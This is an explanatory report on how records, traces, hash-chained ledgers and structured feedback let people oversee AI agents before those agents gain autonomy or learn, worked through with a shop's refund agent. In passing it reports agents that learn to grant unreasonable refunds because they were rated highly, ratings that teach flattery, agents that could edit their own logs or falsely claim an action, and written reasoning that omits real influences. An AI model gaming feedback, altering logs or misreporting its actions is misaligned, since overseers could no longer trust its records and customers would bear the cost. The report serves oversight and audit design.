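# Logging, instrumentation and feedback as prerequisites for more autonomous AI agents

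## Agents, records and degrees of learning

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and repair data. A common piece of advice is to give an agent more freedom to act, or to learn from its own work, only once its actions leave a record and people can correct it in a form that the software can use.

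The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside one from Anthropic that emphasizes the model directing its own processes and tool use. Anthropic's emphasis is more useful for record-keeping, because when the model picks the steps, nobody can work out from the program code alone what the agent did in a given run.

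Most agents of any size are made up of components, each with its own task. In an online shop's complaints agent, for example, one component reads the customer's message, another looks up the order, another decides the refund, and another pays it. The component that decides the refund can grant the full amount, grant part of it, refuse, or pass the case to a member of staff. It is a good example because its mistakes cost money and the customer and the shop may well disagree about whether it got a case right.

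### Records and feedback

Instrumentation is the code, or the interception points between parts, that produce records while an agent runs. The vocabulary comes from ordinary software operations. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for producing such records, explains the usual terms. A log is a stored sequence of time-stamped records of events. The refund component's log, for example, might show a refund of €40 at 14:02. That line is accurate but nearly useless for finding out why the shop paid, because log entries usually lack context such as where a call came from, as the primer points out.

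Spans and traces supply the context. A span is one timed step, such as a call to the model or to a tool, with a link to the step that caused it. A trace joins all the spans of one run, from the request to the last action. If a customer asked for a refund on a lamp that arrived broken, the trace would open with a "root" span for the request, with spans beneath it for the order lookup, the model call that checked the case against the refund policy, and the payment. An engineer can follow the payment back to the model call, and from there to the lookup, provided each span also records enough detail, such as the inputs and the version of the prompt (the written instructions that the model receives). If the lookup returned another customer's order, the refund decision may have been reasonable given the data the model received.

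Feedback is information about whether the agent did well. *DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents that perform services for clients, counts client comments, rework requests, human corrections, successes and failures as experience an agent can learn from, along with execution records. A staff correction such as "should have been €15, the customer kept the lamp" is much more useful than a five-star rating after a refund, because it gives the right answer and the reason for it, while the rating shows only that the customer was pleased. Feedback is structured when the judgement or outcome is stored in fixed fields and linked to the step and version it concerns, so that software can count and retrieve it.

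A shop might keep records to find faults, to hold someone answerable, or to improve the component, and what they must contain depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for a fault needs the model's inputs. An auditor needs to know who authorised the payment and that nobody has altered the record since. Training requires the right answer to each case, which an engineer or auditor can often do without.

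### Acting alone is not the same as learning

Autonomy is how much a component may do without a person's approval, which is separate from whether it learns. A refund component could pay every claim under €20 without approval for three years, using the same prompt, and never change. Another could draft a decision on each claim, store every correction staff make and use it to change later drafts, while a person still approves every payment. Lassiter and Bent also treat autonomy and learning as two of the five dimensions on which they compare systems.

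Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy in five levels by the role left to the user. At the lowest level the user is an operator, such as a member of staff who handles a claim and uses the component to find the relevant clause of the policy. At the second, a collaborator shares the work with the component and can take it over at any moment. At the third, a consultant offers preferences and direction while the component plans and executes. At the fourth, an approver is consulted only when the component is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as refunding more than €200. At the highest level the user is an observer, who can oversee the component only by reading its activity logs and pressing an emergency off-switch.

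Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job. A component can also have different levels for different actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, so that a component might issue small refunds unattended but need a person's approval for large ones.

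ExxonMobil already makes this separation in practice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company scores what a system can do on one five-level scale and what it is allowed to do on another, where the permission score can't exceed the capability score. One of its systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a multi-step repair from a general request, which puts it at level four for capability, but the company permits only level three because an unsupervised repair can corrupt the data systems downstream. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is capable of acting under supervision but is only allowed to advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. These are the company's accounts of its own systems, and they include no comparison with the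 same systems running one level higher. The reasoning still applies to refunds, since staff can rewrite a draft reply to a customer far more easily than they can get money back.

Autonomy and learning are separate, but learning can affect whether an agent's approved level of autonomy still applies. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. Each certificate covers a particular technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) in a particular operating environment, and a change to either can void it. A component that learns may change its own specification. If the shop approved its refund component in March and an automatic process has since rewritten the component's prompt twice, the approval does not cover the current version.

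### Five stages of learning

"Learning maturity", meaning how far a component's behaviour changes from its own experience, has no standard definition, and the published scales rank different things. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes maturity levels for what it calls agent cognition. The lowest level is a single block of software that fails entirely if any part fails, so the scale at least partly measures sound engineering. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) sorts agents by what changes, from the shallowest intervention to the deepest: their tools, skills and memory, then the code that organises their work, then the model itself. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) orders its three levels by how permanent the change is and how much computation it takes, starting with written lessons that the agent stores in memory.

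The last two schemes both rank memory as a shallow form of learning. A working scale can keep that order and add two lower stages in which the software does not change itself. The table also refers to a model's weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine its output.

| Stage | What changes | What makes the change | How to undo an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Put the individual case right by hand |
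| 1 | Prompt, rules or code | People, after reading logs | Restore the previous version |
| 2 | A memory that carries over from one run to the next | The component, as it works | Find and delete the entry, then review the decisions it influenced |
| 3 | Prompts, tools or code | Software, with a test before release | Restore the previous version and repair the test |
| 4 | The model's weights | A training process fed with production data | Return to older weights and lose whatever the model has learned since |

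Stage 4 was uncommon in late 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of tuning weights. That figure does not show how many of them kept a memory.

To compare the degrees of learning, suppose the shop's policy grants a full refund for a lost parcel but not for one the customer signed for. The refund component starts giving full refunds to customers who sign for a parcel and later find an accessory missing.

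At stage 0, the cause of a mistake lies in the prompt, the tools or the model that the shop installed. The same kind of claim tends to produce the same mistake, allowing for some randomness in the model's output, so an engineer can rerun the case to reproduce it. At stage 1, a manager notices the pattern in a week of logs and adds a sentence to the prompt. If the new sentence does harm, the shop can at least find out who added it and when.

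At stage 2, the mistake can appear without anyone editing anything. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents with memory, includes this case, in which the agent remembers full refunds for lost packages and extends them to goods that customers signed for. In another scenario, the agent turns past small refunds into a universal cost-saving rule, which invites abuse.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in a simulation. They ran a customer-service agent with a memory through 100 rounds of simulated interactions and tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it linked refunds with high ratings. The simulation used only one model, but in a related experiment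 with hand-written memories, the group tested seven models and found no unsafe answers from any of them after removing the memory.

How hard such an error is to trace depends on the records. Suppose the refund component settles 200 claims a day, retrieves a bad memory entry in 5% of them, and runs for two weeks before anyone notices. It has then settled 2,800 claims and retrieved the entry for 140 of them. If each trace lists the memory entries retrieved, staff can pull out those 140. Otherwise, they have to check all 2,800. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, call a memory of stored corrections fully reversible, because the underlying model doesn't change. That is true of the component, but the shop still has to deal with the refunds it has paid.

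At stage 3 a program writes the new prompt or code, and the revision must pass a test before it reaches customers. How well the test protects them depends on what it measures. Shao and colleagues let an optimiser revise a coding agent's workflow, meaning the way it organises its steps, over 20 iterations, and kept the version that scored best on coding problems. That version made three independent attempts at an answer and then combined them, which looked harmless, but the agent's refusal rate on a separate benchmark of requests for risky code had dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more dangerous one. A refund component tuned for customer satisfaction could likewise pass its test while paying claims it should refuse. Restoring the old version might take only a minute, but working out that the revision is to blame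 takes longer because it passed its test.

At stage 4, deleting a sentence or an entry can't undo a bad batch of examples, because training spreads the batch's influence across the model's weights, which shape every answer. Shao and colleagues found that safety scores fell consistently in models trained on data they had generated themselves. Safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Those models learned from tasks they had made up, not from customer records, so the percentages are weak evidence about refunds. But repairing a model with further training would probably be difficult there too.

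Difficulty generally rises with each stage, but there are exceptions. A tidy stage 3 component with numbered versions may well be easier to fix than a stage 2 memory of 50,000 entries that nobody has ever pruned. One agent can also have components at different stages, and then an engineer has to find out which one changed before asking why.

### The claim under test

There are still reasons to let agents learn more. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of language-model systems that keep learning after release, argues that a model that stays fixed will perform worse as the cases and the software around it change. It adds that solving a recurring problem once and keeping the solution is better than working it out again each time.

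The claim under test is that records and feedback must be in place before each such step up in autonomy or learning. In Weber and Taneja's design, a component gains autonomy one skill at a time, based on evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation. In *Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, AWS tells customers to collect structured feedback and evaluate changes offline before release, and warns that "runtime self-modification based on noisy feedback makes things worse". *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) presents a theoretical argument that an agent must be reliable before it runs for long periods, and must be able to run for long periods before it improves itself, because otherwise it cannot retain and weigh the evidence for each change.

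None of this is a test. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and a language model as judge, but it measured output quality. It did not compare components that gained autonomy based on evidence with components that gained autonomy without it.

The collapse at round 60 also calls for caution about the loose claim that more autonomous agents need records and feedback. That service agent had both records and feedback, in the form of ratings. The logs made it possible to explain the failure afterwards but did not prevent it, and a rating helped cause it. So if the claim is true, it is true only of particular records and feedback, and their contents matter as much as having them.

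Several kinds of evidence can help test the claim. Researchers can give people or programs fuller or thinner records of failed runs and compare how often they find the faulty step. They can also let agents learn from their own records and measure whether they get better or worse. Surveys and usage data show how many organisations keep such records and how they use them, while investigations of real incidents show whether the records were sufficient. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a set of agents that moved up a stage without usable records and did no worse than agents that had them.

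## What a record of an agent's run must contain

Researchers have suggested ways to record what agents do since at least 2024. That year, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) proposed activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring, and *AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu) set out a scheme of spans. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes the *AgentOps* scheme as a hierarchy, with separate span types for planning, tool use and model calls, among others.

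By 2026 there were many logging methods, and they recorded different things. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agents' logs and compared the logging methods among them on ten criteria. Three criteria cover where in the system a method takes its records, five cover what it stores, and two cover how it captures the information.

| Group | Criterion | What the method must do | Example from the refund system |
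|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Execution | Tie several events to the same run | All steps of one claim share an identifier |
| Where | Invocation | Record single calls to models or tools | The order lookup |
| Where | Communication | Record messages and handovers between agents or components | One component reads the complaint and passes the claim to the refund component |
| What | Execution context | Record which components took part, with their states or relations | The refund component is on its second attempt at the claim |
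| What | Input and result | Keep the content that went in and came out | The order number, and the order details that came back |
| What | Runtime metadata | Record times, cost and the amount of text processed | The model call took two seconds |
| What | Reasoning | Keep any plan or rationale that the agent writes out | "Damaged on arrival, so a refund is due" |
| What | Permission information | Record what the component may do | Refunds up to €50 without approval |
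| How | Integrated instrumentation | Capture events with code inside the agent's software | Extra code around the function that decides refunds |
| How | Boundary interception | Capture events from outside, as calls leave the agent | A gateway in front of the payment service |

A record of a result must include the content that came back, not just a time and a status of "completed". A record of permissions needs more than the agent's name. The line "refund component paid €40" identifies the actor, but an auditor also needs to know whether the component could pay €40 without approval at the time. If the shop cut the limit from €50 to €30 in June, anyone who checked a proper €40 refund from April against the current limit would mistake it for a breach. Each payment's record should therefore contain the limit in force when the payment was made, or point to a dated version of the rule.

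Wang and colleagues found that existing methods commonly record inputs, results, timings and context, but fewer record permissions or reasoning. Their explanation is that logging software can copy a tool's input and output as they pass, whereas someone has to connect a permission rule to the action it covers, and reasoning is available only if the agent writes it out.

Later analysis can't fully repair such a gap. Watson, one of the tools in the survey, infers reasoning that would fit an agent's inputs and outputs, but the agent may never have produced that reasoning. As of 2026, even the reasoning a model writes is only a clue, because the model can leave out something that influenced its decision. An investigator should check the stated reason against the inputs and actions before relying on it.

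Many methods also miss what passes between components. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe a system at IBM that builds dashboards for IT staff. Five of its agents each log their own model and tool calls, so an engineer who wants to follow one request has to join the logs of every agent it reached. Siddharth and colleagues point out that passing the trace's identifier along with the request would make this much easier. In the refund system, the component that reads the complaint and the component that decides the refund would then store the same identifier. Without it, an engineer might have to guess from the timestamps which two records belong together.

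The survey covers mainly research methods, so its findings don't show how often companies' logs lack permissions. But they suggest that a company can't count on a logging tool to capture permissions without extra work.

### Recording from inside and from outside the agent

Most methods in the survey use integrated instrumentation. AgentTrace, for example, replaces an agent's public functions with wrappers, which are pieces of code that run the original function and write records before and after it. When the agent calls a refund function, the wrapper writes a start record with the function's name, a summary of the inputs and the time. It then runs the function and writes a second record with the duration and either a summary of the result or the error.

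AgentTrace sorts its records into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers function calls. The cognitive surface covers prompts, the model's answers and any reasoning the model wrote. The contextual surface covers exchanges with outside systems such as databases. Every record includes an identifier, a timestamp, and the trace and span it belongs to, so an engineer can see which prompt came before which database query.

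A recorder inside the agent can capture details that are hard to get elsewhere, such as the prompt version or the memory entry that a component retrieved. But it covers only code that someone has wrapped, so if the agent writes and runs its own script, the script's actions may leave no record. AgentTrace's summaries of function inputs are another limitation, because they may be enough to spot a fault but not to run the case again.

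AlSayyad and colleagues designed AgentTrace so that a logging failure never stops the agent. That is sensible for an agent that drafts replies. For payments, a shop might prefer to hold each refund until the system has stored a record of it, though refunds would then stop whenever logging broke down. AlSayyad and colleagues say that AgentTrace adds little overhead, but they report no measurements.

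Boundary interception puts the recorder outside the agent, where its calls go out to a tool, the network or the operating system. AgentSight, another method in the survey, attaches probes to the operating system and to the software that encrypts network traffic. This lets it capture the agent's exchanges with its model and the agent's effects on the machine without changing the agent's code.

A gateway in front of the payment service would record every payment request that passed through it, including one from a script that no wrapper covers. It would not record which memory entry led to the amount, and it might not record which component made the request unless the request carried the trace's identifier. It would also miss any request sent directly to the payment service. The refund component could send one if it held the service's password, so the shop should give that password only to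 the gateway.

Records made inside the agent's software and records made outside it complement each other, but Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine them. It is risky for a shop to rely on the inside record alone, because the agent's own software then produces all the evidence about what the agent did. A bug that makes that software pay a customer twice may also make it log only one payment. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its log, whether by accident or not. When a language model writes "I have issued the refund", that sentence may be false, like anything else the model writes.

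The payment provider's statement doesn't depend on the agent's software, so staff can check the agent's log against it. Suppose the log lists 118 refunds for Monday and the statement lists 121. Either list would look normal on its own, but if both include payment identifiers, staff can match them and find the three refunds missing from the log.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

Records from different tools are easier to combine if the tools give the same field the same name. OpenTelemetry publishes naming rules for this purpose, called semantic conventions, including a set for generative AI. This set names common operations, such as calling an agent, calling a model, retrieving documents and running a tool, and lists the fields each span should have.

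OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* shows how much the rules leave open. A span for a call to an agent must always contain the operation type and the model provider, and it must contain the agent's name and version when the software has them. Separate fields record the model that the software requested and the model that answered, because a request for "gpt-4" might get an answer from "gpt-4-0613". If a provider changes the model behind a name, the refund component could start behaving differently although nobody at the shop has changed it, and these two fields would reveal the cause.

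By default, a recorder that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions leaves out the instructions, the chat history and the model's answers. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. It also advises against storing the agent's tool definitions by default, because they can be large. A shop that keeps these defaults may know later that its refund component called a certain model at 14:02 and waited two seconds for an answer, but it won't have a record of the customer's message or the model's decision.

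The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in mid-2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from a company that sells AI infrastructure, reports that they were still marked as in development there on 21 August, with no official release. Names have also changed between versions. Among other changes, version 1.37 renamed the provider field and version 1.38 added a record for evaluation results, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. A search for the old provider name would miss records that use only the new one. OpenTelemetry asks existing tools built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep their old format unless the user chooses otherwise, so two components of the same system may well use different names. The shop should store the conventions' version with each trace.

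Wang, Sun and colleagues caution that even when logs share a format, the same name can mean different things. One tool might record "success" when the payment service accepts a request, and another when the money arrives.

The biggest gap for accountability is permission. In the edition before the move, none of the fields for creating or calling an agent record permission or approval. A company can add its own fields, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

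Traces also take up space, so engineers often keep only a sample. A 10% sample is usually enough to measure how fast a component responds, but it would be a poor basis for correcting mistakes. Of the 140 refund decisions that involved a bad memory entry in the earlier example, the shop would have traces for about 14 and no direct way to find the other 126 customers.

### One refund as a trace

Suppose a customer writes that a €40 lamp arrived with a cracked shade, but that she will keep it. The shop's policy allows €15 for damage if the customer keeps the goods, but the refund component pays her €40. The table shows a trace detailed enough to investigate the mistake. Each span would also include the trace's identifier, T-901, and its own start and end times.

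| Span | Parent | Step | Version or authority | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Handle the claim | Agent 3.2 | Message from customer C-58: shade cracked, keeping the lamp | €40 refunded, reply sent |
| 2 | 1 | Look up the order | Order tool 1.8 | Order 7731 | One lamp, €40, delivered 3 May |
| 3 | 1 | Search memory | Memory as of 5 May | "Damaged lamp" | Entry M-118: "Damaged on arrival: refund in full" |
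| 4 | 1 | Decide the refund (model call) | Prompt 14, policy 9, model requested and model that answered | The customer's message, the order and entry M-118 | Refund €40, "damaged on arrival" |
| 5 | 4 | Check permission | Rule A-7, set by the head of customer service on 2 March | Refund component, €40 | Allowed, limit €50 |
| 6 | 5 | Pay the refund | Payment tool 2.0 | Payment P-552, €40 to customer C-58 | Provider confirms at 14:02:07 |

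Two days later, a member of staff reviews the case and adds a record linked to span 4, noting that the refund should have been €15 because the customer kept the lamp. That record is needed because a run can finish without succeeding. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that runs without any error but produces software with bugs. It also notes that some faults arise before a run starts, while the system sets up its workflow, which is one reason to record versions.

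An engineer looking for the fault would start with the payment and work backwards. The provider paid the amount in the model's output, so the payment step worked. The lookup returned the right order. The model's input included the customer's statement that she was keeping the lamp, so it contained the necessary facts. The likely causes are the memory entry, which contradicts the policy, and the prompt.

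To test whether the memory entry led the model to grant €40, the engineer can replay the model call, say ten times with the entry and ten times without it. If the model grants €40 in nine runs with the entry and only one without it, the entry is probably the cause. The test requires the full text of the message, prompt, policy and memory entry, as well as the model's version and settings. If span 3 contained only "memory searched, one result", the engineer could not run the test.

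The links between parents and children would not have shown that entry M-118 reached the model, because the lookup, the memory search and the model call all have the same parent. Only the model call's input shows that, and it doesn't establish that the entry was a good reason for the refund. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what influences an agent's action and what supports it. They note that a false memory entry can cause an action without supporting it.

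An auditor would care most about spans 5 and 6. They show who set the refund component's limit and when, that the component stayed within it, and that the provider made the payment. The payment was therefore authorised, even though the amount was wrong. The shop can ask who maintains the memory and whether €50 is a sensible limit. The auditor probably wouldn't need the model's settings.

To learn from the staff correction, the component needs the input to span 4, the correction itself and the reason for it. The correction alone, "€15, not €40", might teach the component that lamps should get smaller refunds. The component also needs the policy version, because a correction that is right under policy 9 may be wrong under policy 10. It does not need the name of the person who set the limit for this purpose.

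### Recording a change as proposed until it succeeds

An agent's request to do something doesn't prove that it happened. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) describes a system that turns coding agents' transcripts into a protected record called a ledger. When an agent asks to change a file, Soei records the change as "proposed" and waits for the matching completion. It then marks the change as acknowledged if it succeeded, rejected if it failed, or timed out if no completion arrives within a set time or before the session ends. By default, Soei displays only acknowledged changes as having happened. In a trial on real work, the difference between requested and acknowledged changes affected 1.1% of edit requests.

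The record should keep "timed out" separate from "rejected", especially when money is involved, because only a request that timed out may have gone through. If the payment service doesn't reply to a request to refund €40, the customer may or may not have received the money. A refund component that treats the missing reply as a failure and tries again could pay the customer €80. Both attempts should carry the same payment identifier, so that the payment service can recognise the repeat and staff can check what happened.

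An acknowledgement doesn't show that an action was right. The provider confirmed the €40 for the lamp without any trouble.

### Removing secrets before storage

Agents pass passwords and access keys to tools and repeat them in messages, so these can end up in their logs. Soei filters each record before storing it, keeping only the fields permitted for that type of event. By default, these exclude messages, prompts, reasoning, commands and tool output. Soei's design then scans the remaining text for patterns typical of passwords and keys and replaces any matches with a placeholder. For records that will leave the machine, the design also replaces file paths with codes and keeps the key to those codes outside the ledger.

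The filter has to run before a record is stored because nobody is supposed to edit the ledger afterwards. If a password got in, someone would have to either leave it there or alter a stored record, which would look like tampering.

The list of permitted fields protects better than the scan. A scan can find an access key that always starts with the same letters, but it would probably miss a customer's sentence such as "my password is the name of my dog". The list removes that sentence by leaving out the whole message, so the record also loses everything else the customer wrote, including that she was keeping the lamp.

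### Chaining records so that edits show

A log is tamper-evident if a later change to any record can come to light. Soei relies on hashes for this. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a standard method, always gives the same fingerprint for the same data, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. Khan and K S compute each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it:

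hash = SHA-256(previous hash, record)

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler rule that multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the refund in euros and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the chain starts from 7 and the log contains refunds of €40, €15 and €20. The first hash is 7 × 3 + 40 = 61. The second is 61 × 3 + 15 = 198, which leaves 98. The third is 98 × 3 + 20 = 314, which leaves 14.

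Now suppose someone changes the first refund from €40 to €15 to hide the overpayment for the lamp.

| Record | Hash in the original log | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| First refund, €40 changed to €15 | 61 | 36 |
| Second refund, €15 | 98 | 23 |
| Third refund, €20 | 14 | 89 |

A program that checks the log will compute 36 for the first record, find 61 there and report a mismatch. If the culprit replaces the 61 with 36, the mismatch moves to the second record. Deleting the second refund doesn't work either, because the third hash would then have to be 03 (from 61 × 3 + 20 = 203), and the log has 14. The toy rule is easy to get around by adjusting another amount to compensate, so real systems use something like SHA-256. Khan and K S tested their chain by changing one acknowledgement in the middle of the ledger, and the check detected it.

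A chain can't protect against someone who controls the whole log. That person can change the first refund and use the formula to recompute all three hashes as 36, 23 and 89, which form a valid chain. Removing the most recent record is even easier, since the remaining hashes, 61 and 98, are still a valid chain.

The shop can detect tampering by keeping a hash somewhere that a person who can rewrite the log can't reach. If it had sent the log's last hash, 14, to its auditor that evening, a log ending in 89 or 98 would show that someone had changed the entries. A shop that sends a hash every midnight leaves the day's refunds open to rewriting until then.

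A hash chain can't reveal events that were never logged. If a staff member issues a refund directly on the payment provider's website, the chain remains valid and contains no trace of it. Soei has the same weakness because it builds its ledger from transcripts that the coding tool writes, so its chain can't show what the tool left out. To find unlogged events, the shop has to compare its log with an outside record, such as the provider's statement.

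Tamper-evident logs seem to be uncommon in research on agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few reported them, though they don't claim their review covers the whole field.

### What a record without content can do

Soei's ledger contains no messages, prompts or file contents. An auditor could still use a refund ledger of this kind to check that payment P-552 took place at 14:02, that the component had permission under rule A-7, that the provider confirmed the payment, and that the entries still match a hash the auditor holds.

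But nobody could replay the refund decision from it, because it lacks the customer's message and the memory entry. When Khan and K S report that their ledger "replays deterministically", they mean that software computed the same results from the ledger twice, without running the agent again. The missing information also makes learning harder, because a correction is hard to apply to new cases without the facts of the old one.

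A shop could get most of both benefits by keeping the messages in an archive that few people can open and recording only a hash of each one in the ledger. An engineer who replays a case can then check the message against its hash to confirm that it is the original. Someone could still identify a short message by hashing a list of likely phrases and looking for a match. Adding a random string to each message before hashing it prevents this, as long as the string stays in the restricted archive.

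With this arrangement, the shop can delete a customer's message without breaking the chain, because the ledger never contained it. The shop keeps the evidence about the payment but can no longer rerun the case, so it has to choose the cases it wants for testing and training before it deletes their content.

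## What structured feedback must contain

Even a complete trace of a refund doesn't show whether the refund was right. That judgement has to come from another source, such as the customer, a staff member, an automated test or the customer's bank. It may arrive within seconds or after several months.

### Signals a component can receive

A rating shows how pleased a customer is, and it usually comes within minutes. But few people leave one, and those who do tend to be very pleased or, more often, very displeased, as Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) explain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. Suppose 800 of a shop's 1,000 customers are satisfied, and 2% of them leave a rating, compared with 20% of the dissatisfied customers. The shop receives 16 good ratings and 40 bad ones, an approval rate of 29%, although 80% of its customers are satisfied.

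Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco simulated this problem on a public set of model answers, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for true quality. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction cut the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied a rough idea of how often people leave good ratings and how far bad ones outnumber them. Without that information, the error was still 22 to 33 points. A shop can avoid the problem by having staff judge a random sample of claims, including those nobody complained about. Learning from ratings can also teach a model to flatter, which is part of the reason OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

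Staff corrections include the right answer, but they come when someone reviews the case, perhaps a day or two later. They can also mislead when staff change things that don't matter. If a clerk rewrites the greeting in a reply but leaves the refund alone, a simple count will include that as a correction even though the refund decision was right. This would inflate the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to change, which some proposals use to decide whether a component should get more autonomy.

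Researchers disagree about how useful corrections from ordinary users are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, collected the feedback that people give in passing in two large sets of chat logs. Using the content of that feedback improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such feedback looks weak because researchers evaluate it badly. They had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback, partly on artificial cases where the right result was known. Revisions with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when only the feedback had made the fix possible, language models judging the revisions often preferred the worse answer. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, a team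 that uses a language model to check whether corrections help may discard useful ones.

Acceptance means that someone let the output stand. It is recorded as soon as a person clicks "approve", but people approve things for many reasons. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with one user who accepted poor answers and fixed them by hand because that was quicker than asking again, and another who pasted in answers without thinking about feedback when time was short. A log would show an acceptance in both cases. A reversal, such as a manager overturning a refusal a week later, is stronger evidence because it took some effort, but the manager may have been placating an angry customer whose claim was invalid.

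Automatic tests take seconds, but they check only the conditions someone thought to write down. A test that no refund exceeds the price of the order would pass the €40 refund for the cracked lamp. Software tests have the same weakness. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites one examination in which 29.6% of "plausible" fixes by AI models were found on retesting to be wrong or to have broken something else. In another, a manual audit reduced GPT-4's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. These models are now old, but a better model would not fix the gaps in the tests.

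An escalation, in which a component passes a case to a person, shows that the component's rules didn't cover the case or its confidence was too low. The signal is immediate, though the person's answer may take hours. The number of escalations is a poor measure of accuracy, because a component doesn't escalate cases it gets wrong with high confidence. Treating every escalation as a failure is also risky. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a technical-support project that counted a customer's request for human help as a large penalty. That makes sense if the automatic answer should have been enough, but a refund component that learned from the same penalty might guess at a €300 claim that it should hand over.

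Hassan and colleagues propose a more useful way for coding agents to escalate to a person. The agent sends a structured request for advice, and the person answers with a document that the system stores and versions. The question and its answer stay together, so a later agent can find both. They haven't tested this design.

Delayed outcomes come closest to what the shop cares about, but they are the slowest to arrive and often one-sided. A customer who gets too little may dispute the payment through her bank weeks later, while one who gets too much will probably keep quiet. A component could therefore nearly eliminate its disputes by overpaying everyone.

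Delay also creates bias. A version released two weeks ago will have few disputes because most haven't arrived yet. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated clicks on two popular news articles arriving early, a system's performance looked 1.3 times as high in training as in testing. They recommend waiting the same fixed time for every decision and recording a default result if no feedback arrives. For example, a shop might wait 60 days and then record "no dispute within 60 days", which is more accurate than "correct".

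### The fields of a feedback record

The correction to the €40 lamp refund could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Trace T-901, span 4 (the refund decision) | Software blames the whole run, including the order lookup, which worked |
| Component version | Agent 3.2, prompt 14, policy 9, model that answered | Nobody can tell whether a later version has already fixed the fault |
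| Who judged | Staff member S-12 | A customer's opinion counts the same as a policy expert's |
| How the case was chosen | Weekly random sample | The error rate among complaints passes for the error rate overall |
| Judgement | Wrong amount | Software can't count this kind of error |
| Reason | Goods kept; policy allows €15 for damage | Nobody can apply the correction to other cases |
| Corrected output | €15 | The component has no right answer to learn from |
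| Date | 7 May | The shop can't tell how long such judgements take |

If the customer thinks €40 was right and the staff member thinks €15 was, the shop should record the two answers separately. The reason works best as a code from a short list, such as "goods kept", with space to add a sentence. The code lets the shop count how often each reason comes up, and the sentence covers anything the list leaves out.

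Other signals fill fewer fields. A thumbs-up includes no reason or corrected output, and the shop often can't link it to a step because the customer saw only the final reply. A bank dispute includes a reason but identifies the transaction by payment number, so the shop needs the trace to find the decision that led to the dispute.

### Why users' feedback is often too vague

People rarely volunteer feedback of this quality. Sharma and colleagues at Adobe and Johns Hopkins University cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which fewer than 4% contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

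To find out why, they interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had little experience of using such systems for complex tasks. Sharma and colleagues identified four barriers from the interviews:

- The system drifts away from the user's goal, and the user gives up or starts again.
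- Checking an answer takes so much effort that the user skips it.
- The user can see that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the system doesn't ask.
- The user gives too little detail, often just repeating the request.

Some of the inexperienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback at all.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with tools to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two answers side by side, or open a panel where the model generated questions about vague feedback. Twenty people completed two writing tasks, such as a fellowship application, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, and spent at least 20 minutes on each.

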